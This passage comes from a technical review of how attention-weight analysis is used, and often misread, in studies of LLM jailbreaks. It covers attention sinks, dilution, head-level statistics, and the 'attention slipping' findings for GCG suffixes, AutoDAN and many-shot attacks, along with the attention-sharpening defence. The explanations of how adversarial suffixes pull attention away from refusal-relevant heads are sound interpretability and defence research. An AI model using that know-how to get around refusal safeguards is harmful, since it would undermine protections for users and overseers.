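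The factor 1 − s therefore in effect scales the whole head's output, and a rescaled heatmap leaves it out. A head with weights of 0.98 on the sink and 0.012 on the request also gets a rescaled request weight of 0.60, so it would look just like prompt A in the table, although the request's weight in its output is only a fifth as large. Fu and colleagues plot the average of 1 − s for every head of Llama-3.1-8B and find that some heads are consistently active while many contribute little. A heatmap of 1 − s next to the rescaled one would show both the scale and the relative weights.

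The result also depends on whether heads are rescaled before or after averaging. If that nearly inactive head is averaged with a second head that puts 0.50 on the sink and 0.05 on the request, the request gets 0.35 when each head is rescaled first. It gets 0.12 when the average is rescaled instead, because the inactive head then counts for less. Vig and Belinkov handle inactive heads by excluding rows that put more than 90% of their attention on the first token before measuring how widely attention spreads.

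Undetected sinks can distort an average. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention over all layers and heads to see how it declines with distance. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average was about 90% lower at 80 tokens back than at 5, but at exactly 100 tokens it was 3.7 times as high as at 5. Some of the pairs sampled at that distance had the start of the text as their target, and the sink there dominated the average. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

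The sink can be a token other than the first. *Surgery* (2026) defines it as whichever token receives the most attention from the others, and reports that its strength varies between heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a translation model studied in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the marker at the end of the source sentence receives about 83% of attention and the content words only 12%. gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next have no first-token sink because their designs give heads another way to stay inactive. Before removing any columns, it helps to check which ones stay bright across unrelated prompts.

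Researchers disagree about whether a sink carries information. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero and found a negligible loss in performance. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis claiming that the sink encodes global information and affects the output. In a Llama chat prompt, the causal mask lets the start token attend only to itself, so its value is the same in every prompt and can't contain information about the request, though a sink later in the text could.

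Leaving the sink out of a heatmap is also different from deleting the token from the prompt. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token always first. When they then left it out, the sink disappeared and prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

### Lining up prompts of different lengths

The thirtieth token might belong to the harmful request in one prompt and to a role-play scenario in another, so subtracting one map from another cell by cell makes no sense. Researchers instead label spans: the start token, the system text, the harmful request, the added text, the final template tokens and any remaining markers. Adding up the last position's weights within each span gives a short row that sums to 1 and has the same columns for every prompt.

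The researcher assembles the prompt, so they know where an adversarial suffix begins and ends. However, the tokenizer can merge characters across a boundary, so tokenizing the request separately may give slightly different tokens. The safest method is to find the spans by their character positions in the finished prompt.

Poems are harder because the harmful content runs through the whole text. Sorokoletova and colleagues had three language models label figurative, harmful and technical passages, and refined the method on 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts until the labels fully matched human annotators' labels. A token can have several labels, so the totals for different labels can overlap.

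Summing a head's weights over a span gives the total weight on that part of the prompt, while averaging them gives the weight per token. Sorokoletova and colleagues use means because their poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose versions, and longer spans collect more weight. But a mean also depends on the length of the whole prompt. If a head spread its weight evenly, every mean in a prompt 3.3 times as long would be only 30% as large. A classifier could then tell poems from prose by length alone.

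Another option is to divide a span's share of the weight by its share of the tokens. A 20-token request in a 100-token prompt scores 1 if it receives 0.20 of the weight, as it would if attention were spread evenly. This works best after removing the sink, which would otherwise push most other spans far below 1.

### How added text dilutes attention

Suppose the last position of a plain request gives 0.60 to the first token, 0.20 to the request and 0.20 to the template. A researcher then adds some text, and the exponentials of its attention scores have the same total as those of all the original tokens together. The denominator of the softmax doubles, so every original share halves:

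| | First token | Request | Added text | Template | Request ÷ template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without added text | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | 1 |
| With added text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |

The weight on the request has fallen by half, although none of its scores has changed. In general, let Z be the sum of the exponentials over the original positions and A the sum over the added text. A span with share p before the addition then has the share

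p′ = p × Z / (Z + A) = p × (1 − a)

where a = A / (Z + A) is the share that the added text receives. The factor is the same for every original span, so it cancels when one span's share is divided by another's. The ratio of request to template stays at 1.

This gives a simple test that needs only attention weights. If the request's weight was 0.20 and the added text takes 0.50, dilution alone would reduce the request's weight to 0.10. An observed weight of 0.04 would mean that the request has also lost weight relative to the other original tokens, since its share of the weight on all original tokens would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 (0.04 divided by 0.50). *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) similarly rescales the weights within a model's response to sum to 1, but for a different purpose.

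Removing the sink doesn't correct for dilution and can make it look worse. In the table, the request's share falls from 0.20 to 0.10 with the first token included, but from 0.50 to 0.14 when that token is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled. The sink held most of the original weight, and the added text makes up most of what remains after its removal.

When dilution halves the attention weight on a request, the request contributes half as much to the head's output, which might be enough to affect refusal. But dilution is a poor explanation of why an attack works, because harmless text with the same attention scores would dilute the request just as much.

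In a real prompt, the original scores will usually change as well. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a score depends partly on the distance between two tokens. Text added after the request moves the request further from the final template tokens, while the distances among the template tokens stay the same. From the second layer onwards, the query at the last position can also contain information from the added text. A fall in the ratio of request to template is therefore evidence of more than dilution, but it isn't yet evidence of an attack, because added text can have these effects without being one.

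### Comparison prompts

The most useful comparison prompt keeps the same request but replaces the attack text with harmless text of the same length. Attention is diluted by a similar amount and the distances between tokens are the same, so a further drop in attention in the attack prompt needs another explanation. The researcher should also check that the model still refuses the comparison prompt, since any long addition might weaken refusal.

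Hu and colleagues make part of this comparison. Their adversarial suffixes are always 60 tokens long. At the start of the search, before optimisation, the median head of Gemma-2-9B gives the request about 0.8 times the weight it gives the same request without a suffix. By the end, the ratio is about 0.3. The drop to 0.8 comes from having a suffix at all, so only the further drop to 0.3 can reflect the optimisation. Even that further drop may be partly dilution, because optimised tokens can have higher scores than the tokens they replace.

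For other attacks, Hu and colleagues replace between 12.5% and 100% of the jailbreak text with the placeholder "x". This keeps the length roughly constant, but a long run of identical tokens isn't ordinary text. Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappeared in Llama models when the whole input was one repeated token, but most remained when the tokens were random. A chat prompt still opens with its normal start token, so its sink may well survive, but ordinary harmless sentences would be a safer comparison.

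A successful suffix differs from harmless prose in many ways, including its odd spelling and punctuation, and any of these could explain a difference in attention. A failed suffix from the same search shares most of these features, so a difference in attention between successful and failed suffixes is more likely to be related to success.

Pairing prompts by using each request once in every condition also helps. Requests vary in length, wording and how readily a model refuses them, and this variation can be larger than the effect of an attack. With paired prompts, the researcher can compute the difference between conditions for each request and average these differences.

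Paired prompts can still differ in more than the intended feature. Sorokoletova and colleagues added rhyme to 30 prose requests that the model had refused, and 7 then produced unsafe answers. The rewriting had replaced explicit harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and this change in wording, not the rhyme, caused the unsafe answers. Dangal and Shakya report a similar flaw in their experiment on inserted commas. They placed the commas at chosen points in a sentence but the comparison words at random points, so position may explain part of the difference.

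### Testing 1,024 heads

According to *AttentionViz* (2023), most attention visualisations show one input at a time, so an analyst has to check a pattern prompt by prompt. With 1,024 maps to choose from, an analyst can easily find one that fits almost any explanation of a single prompt. Statistical tests over many prompts are better, but with so many heads, some can pass by chance.

Suppose a jailbreak has no effect on attention, and a researcher tests all 1,024 heads for a difference at p < 0.05. On average, 0.05 × 1,024 ≈ 51 heads will pass by chance. In a layer-by-head heatmap of "significant" heads, some of these would probably sit next to each other and look like a meaningful cluster. Testing four spans per head raises the average to about 205 false positives. Heads also tend to change together, which doesn't alter the average but makes the number in any one study less predictable.

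The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dangal and Shakya applied it to about 63 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0008. For 1,024 heads the threshold falls to 0.00005, which some tests can't reach in a small study. A two-sided sign test counts only how many pairs changed in each direction, so 15 pairs that all change the same way give p = 0.00006. No head can pass with fewer than 16 pairs, however large the effect.

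A less strict method is to choose heads on half of the requests and test them on the other half. Of 51 heads that pass the first test by chance, only two or three would be expected to pass the second at p < 0.05. All jailbreaks of the same request must go in the same half, because they aren't independent.

The sample size is the number of requests, not the number of heads. Hu and colleagues plot the distribution of their measure across all layers and heads. The width of that distribution shows how much heads differ from one another. It doesn't show how much the result would vary with a new set of requests, because 1,024 heads measured on one prompt are still a sample of one prompt.

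### "Attention" heatmaps without attention weights

Some heatmaps labelled as attention show something else. For example, the introduction to *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes calculating and visualising attention weights for prompts in several languages, but the method section describes removing one word at a time from a prompt for Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. The researchers measure each word's importance by how much the model's loss on a given label changes when the word is removed. They chose this method because it takes less computation than gradient-based methods, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, and gives similar results.

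Li and colleagues then rescale the importance values within each prompt so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For example, values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 become 0, 0.38 and 1, and so do values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The colours therefore rank the words within one prompt, but their strength can't be reliably compared between prompts.

Li and colleagues report that "attention" concentrates on words such as "drugs" when the model refuses a plain question, and spreads out when a jailbreak template surrounds the question. They measure this "attention" by deleting words, which gives evidence about which words affect the loss. Because deletion is an intervention, this evidence is in one respect stronger than an attention map. But it doesn't directly show where any head attends, since a word can affect the output through many heads and MLPs. The study therefore doesn't support the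 claim that attention weights move away from harmful requests.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) can cause a similar confusion. It detects jailbreaks from "multi-head attention representations", which are the outputs of attention layers. For a 100-token prompt, the attention output of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B is a 100 × 4,096 table of positive and negative numbers, while an attention map is 100 × 100 and each row sums to 1.

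The dimensions of the data are often the quickest way to tell what a paper measured. Access to the model is another clue, because outside researchers can't read the attention weights if the developer offers only a service that returns text. They can still delete words from a prompt and compare the answers.

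## Does attention explain what a model does?

Attention weights contain some information about which parts of a text influence a model's answer. But a head can give a large weight to a word that has no effect on the answer, and the answer can depend on a word that gets almost no weight. Researchers have tested how well weights match influence since 2019, first in small text classifiers and later in language models, including Llama.

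### Changing the weights of a classifier

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer weights and sums these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the sum. The tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones and recognising diabetes patients from their hospital discharge summaries.

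If attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the output's sensitivity to each word (the gradient) and the change in the output after deleting the word (leave-one-out). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

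On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two measures ranked about two in three pairs of words in the same order. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about importance, but on almost all datasets these two measures agreed with each other better than leave-one-out agreed with attention. Attention also did much better in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, with a τ of about 0.65 on film reviews. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement, because its vector for a word already contains information from other words, so the weight on that vector doesn't reflect that word alone.

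They also expected that moving attention to different words would change the prediction. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and found very different weights for many texts. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Diabetes predictions were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, altering the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are nearly enough to identify it.

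In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted attention weights instead of moving them, in models that sorted texts into five or ten categories. They set one item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Removing the most attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the model they discuss most, for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the category, even though this model usually attends to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

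Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the model's predicted category changed. Starting with the largest attention weights often took fewer removals than a random order, and ordering the items by gradient usually took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

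### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, so it might never produce the weights that a researcher inserts afterwards. The search for altered weights is also loosely constrained, because an average film review has 179 tokens, so the researcher can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number. Even if a second set of weights gives the same prediction, the first set can still be one of several valid explanations.

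*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) raises the same objection to inserted weights. Its experiments avoid the problem by changing the training to produce models whose own attention weights can mislead someone inspecting them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the classifiers needed attention in the first place. They trained versions that had to give every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1:

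| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

The model hardly needs attention in the first two tasks, so changing the weights unsurprisingly has little effect. Jain and Wallace also found the weakest agreement between attention weights and gradients on the baseball and hockey posts.

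In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether learned attention weights contain useful information. They copied the weights from a trained BiLSTM into a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On a diabetes task, the simpler model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights. They also trained a second BiLSTM to keep the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. With those weights, the simpler model scored 0.503. This suggests the original weights were not arbitrary, although the two BiLSTMs' weights did equally well on an anaemia task.

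### From these classifiers to Llama

The 2019 experiments show that a heatmap can look convincing without identifying what a prediction depends on. They tell us little about Llama, where attention has a different role. In a BiLSTM, information moves between words before the attention layer, so the model can often still work with equal attention weights. In Llama, information can move between positions only through attention, so the model can't work without it, though it may work without many individual heads. A researcher who interprets one head's map should therefore first check that the head affects the model's output.

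The mixing that Jain and Wallace blame for weak agreement is probably a bigger problem in Llama. Both 2019 studies found attention more reliable when each vector represented a single word. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector does so only at the input to the first of 32 layers.

Classifiers and language models also differ in their outputs. Serrano and Smith could count how often a text changed category, but they warn that this test would be too crude for a language model, where almost anything might change the next word. A refusal study can restore a clear outcome by grouping answers into refusals and harmful answers. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection then applies again, because there are thousands of weights to alter and only one outcome to preserve. Finding altered weights that leave a refusal in place would be weak evidence about why the model refused.

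### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight can mislead for a simpler reason, which is that it is only half of a product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the content from position j, after the head has applied its value matrix and its output matrix. They propose measuring the length of each term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight αᵢⱼ alone.

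Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, and the refusal direction is (1, 0):

| | Weight | Content | Contribution | Length | Amount along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 10) | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 0 |

A heatmap of weights would highlight A, but B's contribution is five times as long as A's. None of B's contribution lies along the refusal direction, however, so A is the more relevant token for a study of refusal, at least for this head's direct effect. Length accounts for the size of the content but ignores its direction. Two long contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out.

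Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and applied their measure. BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the special markers that separate passages, but these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the content vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to be offset by shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so there was almost no such offset.

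Common words also had shorter content vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller on average. A map of BERT's attention weights therefore overstates how much the model takes from punctuation and common words. A map of Llama's attention weights likewise overstates how much that model takes from attention sinks.

This matters when two parts of a jailbreak prompt contain different kinds of tokens. An adversarial suffix may have many punctuation marks, while the harmful request is mostly ordinary words. If Llama treats punctuation as BERT does, attention weights would exaggerate the suffix's influence. The dominance score that Ben-Tov and colleagues use for suffixes is based on head outputs, so it avoids this problem.

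### Raising attention to function words

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported an experiment in which they raised attention weights in models that generate text. They had proposed that function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, act as relays that gather information from nearby text and make it available later. If the relays work through attention to these words, raising that attention should help the model use earlier text.

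They added a constant to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. With the largest constant, 2, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, an older open model, and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

These increases are smaller than the constant suggests. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, but all function words in a row get the same boost, so normalization cancels part of it. Even so, if function words started with 30% of a row's weight, each should end up with about 2.5 times its original weight. A 24% rise fits a row in which function words already had almost 80% of the weight. The heads that dominate the average may therefore have had little room to change.

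The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, by 5 percentage points at a distance of ten tokens. This drop was measured with the smallest constant, 0.1, which can raise a weight by at most about 11%.

Dangal and Shakya call the result for Llama-3.2-3B preliminary. They used only two random seeds on each Llama model, and they verified the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Several of the null results are at 40 to 90 tokens, where attention sinks might have absorbed the change.

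It is also unclear what the percentage points measure. They are changes in "degradation", which the paper defines only as the decline of attention with distance. The paper describes these results as behavioural but does not define degradation for the model's predictions.

A separate experiment measured retrieval directly. Each text contained four similar facts about invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence that the decline of attention doesn't predict retrieval. But attention also declines more in Llama-3.2-1B, by 90% at that distance compared with 82% in OPT-1.3B, so this difference is what we would expect if attention and retrieval were linked. The results within each model support their claim better, because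 both models retrieved names more often at longer distances, where attention was weaker. However, the spacing between the facts also changed, which could explain the improvement.

Together, these experiments are modest evidence that average attention is a poor guide to what a model uses. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the models had no chat training and the intervention changed all heads at once. A few heads could control refusal even if a uniform change across all heads had no effect.

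### An important position with almost no attention

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, June 2026) shows a clearer mismatch, though in a much smaller model. Konda trained two-layer transformers with about 500,000 parameters on a problem from number theory, deciding whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank indicates, roughly, whether it has finitely or infinitely many points with rational coordinates. The model receives 128 numbers computed from the curve and is about 99% accurate.

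Konda used activation patching to find which of the 128 positions affect the answer. He copied the running state at one position from a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve, and then computed

effect = (patched output − original output) / (rank-0 output − original output)

where the output is the difference between the model's scores for the two ranks. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the output moved all the way to its value for the other curve. The table compares the average effect over 200 pairs of curves with the weights in one first-layer head:

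| Position | Attention weight | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The attention weights indicated which kind of position mattered, but not which individual positions mattered most. Across 50 trained models, 198 of 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime-numbered positions than to others, and in this problem the numbers at prime positions determine the rest. However, position 31 received almost no attention even though it had the largest effect of all, and position 11 had little effect despite receiving the most attention in the table.

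The two measures aren't fully comparable because the weights come from one head, while a patched value can affect the output through every head. A small weight on a long content vector could also produce this result. Even the largest effect moved the output by only 3.4% of the distance between the two curves, so no single position determines the answer. The lesson for jailbreak heatmaps is that attention to a whole span, such as the harmful request, may be more trustworthy than the ranking of words within it.

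### Learning which heads to count

If some heads are informative and others aren't, averaging them wastes information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head's weights should count. Their method, AT2, gives each part of a prompt the score

score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to part s while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 coefficients.

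Suppose one head gives 0.4 to the first sentence of a prompt and 0.1 to the second, and another head gives 0.1 and 0.6. A plain average ranks the second sentence higher, at 0.35 against 0.25. A weighted sum with coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second ranks the first sentence higher, at 0.41 against 0.16.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they ran 32 ablations, each hiding a random selection of prompt tokens from all heads, and recorded how likely the model still was to give its original answer. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how this likelihood changed. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but the same coefficients work for new prompts without further ablations.

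The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on summarisation and question-answering tasks. One measure of accuracy was how much less likely the original answer became when the five highest-scoring parts were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals.

AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients on these measures. It did about as well as a method that fits separate scores to each prompt, which needs at least 32 additional forward passes per prompt to reach similar accuracy. AT2 also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was especially poor. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked on the specific tasks.

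This is good evidence that attention weights can predict influence once ablations have shown which heads' weights to trust. It doesn't show that the heads with large coefficients cause the answer, because a head can be a useful indicator merely by attending to the same words as the heads that do cause it. The training examples were also ordinary prompts, so before using such scores to explain jailbreaks, a researcher would need to compare them with ablations on jailbreak prompts, measuring the effect on refusal.

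### What an intervention can prove

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. If removing a head stops refusals, the model needed that head to refuse those prompts. If nothing changes, the head may still have contributed. Kadem and Zheng point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that two heads may do the same job, so removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. Later components can also compensate for a missing head.

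Attention knockout tests whether the model depends on a direct path between two sets of positions. If an attack still works after a researcher stops the last prompt position from attending to the adversarial suffix, information from the suffix may have reached that position through one of the other final template tokens. Stopping all five final template tokens from attending to the suffix is a stronger test.

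Activation patching can test whether an activation is enough to produce a behaviour. If a researcher copies an attention head's output from a run where the model refused into one where it complied, and the model now refuses, that output was sufficient given everything else in the second run. Replacing the head's output in the refusing run with its output from the complying run tests whether the original output was necessary for the refusal.

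Necessity and sufficiency can come apart, as a model with only two relevant heads shows:

| How the heads work | Remove one head from a run that refuses | Patch one head into a run that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Either head can trigger refusal | The model still refuses | The model refuses |
| Refusal needs both heads | The model complies | The model still complies |

A researcher using only ablation would miss both heads in the first case, and one patching single heads in this direction would miss them in the second. Testing heads individually and in groups helps with both problems.

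All these interventions can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Suppose part of a head's output always lies between 2.8 and 3.2. Setting it to zero removes the information it carries about the prompt, but also gives later layers a value they have never received. Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation, which instead replaces the output with its average, here about 3. This removes the same information and keeps the value within its usual range, although a combination of several averages may still be unusual.

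Knockout has a similar side effect because the remaining weights must sum to 1. If the blocked positions held 0.9 of a head's weight, every other weight becomes ten times as large. If most of the blocked weight was on an attention sink, which adds almost nothing to the head's output, that output also becomes about ten times as large. In activation patching, the copied value may be normal in its original run but fit poorly with the rest of the new run.

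A change in behaviour after an intervention might come from general damage to the model rather than the mechanism under study. Repeating the intervention on randomly chosen heads or positions, with a change of similar size, shows how much damage alone can change behaviour. Running it on harmless prompts shows whether the model can still answer normally. Researchers should also read some of the outputs, since a damaged model may stop refusing only because it no longer writes coherent text.

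## Does attention move away from the harmful request?

As an automatic search improves an adversarial suffix, the attention weight on the harmful request falls, in one model to less than half its starting value. Hu and colleagues, who measured this in four open models, conclude that the fall leads to the jailbreak, but they didn't test that directly. In an experiment from June 2026, jailbreak text drew attention away from the request about as much when a model refused as when it complied.

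The idea that attention moves away from the harmful request is older than the name "attention slipping". In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that add most along the refusal direction when a model processes harmful instructions. When the prompt included an adversarial suffix, these heads added much less along that direction, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. Random suffixes had a much weaker effect. In October 2024, *Feint and Attack* suggested a general link between attention and successful attacks, based on examples of Llama-2-7B-chat attention weights averaged over layers.

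### The attention rate

Let p(before) be the total weight that one head gives to the harmful request from the last prompt position, and p(after) the same total with the jailbreak text around the request. Hu and colleagues define the attention rate of that head as

rate = p(after) / p(before)

Suppose the request has three tokens, and one head gives them weights of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 in the plain prompt, for a total of 0.20. With a suffix, the weights fall to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.06. The rate is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, so the head's attention to the request has fallen by 70%. The rate exceeds 1 if a head attends to the request more with the added text than without it.

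Hu and colleagues mostly report the distribution of rates over all layers and heads, which counts every head equally. Since many heads attend mostly to the first token, a median may poorly reflect the few that attend strongly to the request. Arditi and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing heads by their contribution to refusal before looking at attention.

### What happens during a suffix search

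For their main experiment, Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set, and ran the suffix search GCG for 2,000 steps on each of the four models. In Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 while the suffix stayed at 60 tokens.

The paper reports a significant drop in all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, it gives only a plot of the distribution, without a median, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with Gemma's.

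More seriously, most of the attacks on Llama probably failed. In a later experiment with nearly the same settings, the search succeeded on 11% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues describe Gemma-2-9B as resistant to this attack too. They don't mention removing failed attacks before measuring attention. If they kept those attacks, attention fell in most of the Llama data even though the model still refused, so a fall in attention would not be enough for a jailbreak.

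The roughly 11 successes and 89 failures on one model would have allowed a comparison between successful and failed suffixes of equal length from the same kind of search. If attention slipping explains jailbreaks, the rate should be lower for the suffixes that worked.

### How much of the fall is dilution?

The rate may start below 1 because the added text dilutes attention. The suffix stays the same length, so the further fall must come from changes in the attention scores.

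The suffix tokens may have gained higher scores, or the request's own scores may have dropped. Both can produce the same attention rate, as this invented example for one head shows:

| | Request | Suffix | Everything else | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.20 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Start of search | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| End, if the suffix scores rose by 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
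| End, if the request scores fell by 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.3 |

If the suffix scores rose, the suffix took weight from the whole original prompt, and the request's weight relative to the rest of that prompt stayed at one part in four. If the request scores fell, the head moved attention away from the request in particular, and the request's weight relative to everything else dropped to a third of what it was.

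The attention rate alone doesn't show whether attention moved from the harmful request to the suffix or to the template. Hu and colleagues would also have needed to report the weight on one of those. The difference affects their explanation, which is that the model stops refusing because too little of the harmful request gets through. But if the suffix takes 70% of a head's weight, it also supplies much more of the head's output, and that content might be what changes the answer.

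### Replacing the added text with a placeholder

Attention can be tracked at each step of a suffix search. Other jailbreaks, such as AutoDAN and many-shot prompts, don't have such a sequence of steps, so Hu and colleagues started from finished jailbreak prompts. They replaced a random part of the jailbreak text with the placeholder "x" and left the harmful request as it was. The replaced share was 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0%.

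This test covered all four models and used GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot prompts. The many-shot prompts contained only eight examples each, because longer prompts needed more memory than was available. As more of the original jailbreak text remained, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell.

This extends the pattern from the suffix experiment to readable prompts and to text placed before the request. It also shows attention and attack success changing together in steps, whereas the suffix experiment compared two distributions.

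This test adds little evidence about cause. Restoring the jailbreak text changes attention to the request, but it also changes everything else that depends on that text. The number of ordinary words in the prompt also rises with the success rate, which doesn't show that ordinary words cause jailbreaks. Any normal paragraph might also attract more attention than a run of "x" tokens, and so reduce attention to the request.

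Hu and colleagues also tested two existing defences. Token Highlighter weakens the input tokens that do most to make the model agree. SmoothLLM randomly changes 20 copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Stronger settings of either defence lowered the success of GCG attacks and raised the attention rate. But both defences damage the suffix, which should make it work less well and attract less attention, whether or not one effect causes the other.

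Some later work assumes this explanation is correct. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) cites attention slipping as the reason for a step called "attention realignment", which computes an "attention score" for each token from gradients and weakens the tokens with the highest scores. The step doesn't measure attention weights, so even if the defence works, that isn't evidence that attention slips.

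### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues also designed a defence that changes attention directly. Attention sharpening divides the attention scores on the prompt by a temperature T below 1 while the model writes its answer:

α′ᵢ = P × exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score on prompt token i, the sum covers all prompt tokens, and P is the head's total weight on the prompt before the change. Multiplying by P keeps the split of attention between the prompt and the answer written so far the same, so only the distribution within the prompt changes.

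Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising every weight to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.4 the power is 2.5, which makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. The following invented head attends to three tokens:

| | Start token | Request token | Suffix token |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| T = 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Sharpening moved attention away from the request in this head because other tokens already had more weight. It restores attention to the request only where a request token still has one of the highest weights. The formula covers the whole input, including the chat template, so in heads with a strong attention sink it would mostly move weight to the sink and shrink the head's output. This could affect many heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

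To test the defence, Hu and colleagues collected successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. They measured helpfulness with the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. They chose a separate temperature for each model:

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without defence | Win rate with sharpening |
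|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Without the defence, attack success is 100% in every model because the test set contains only prompts that had worked. This probably exaggerates the defence's benefit. The models' output is partly random, so some of these prompts would fail on a second attempt even without the defence.

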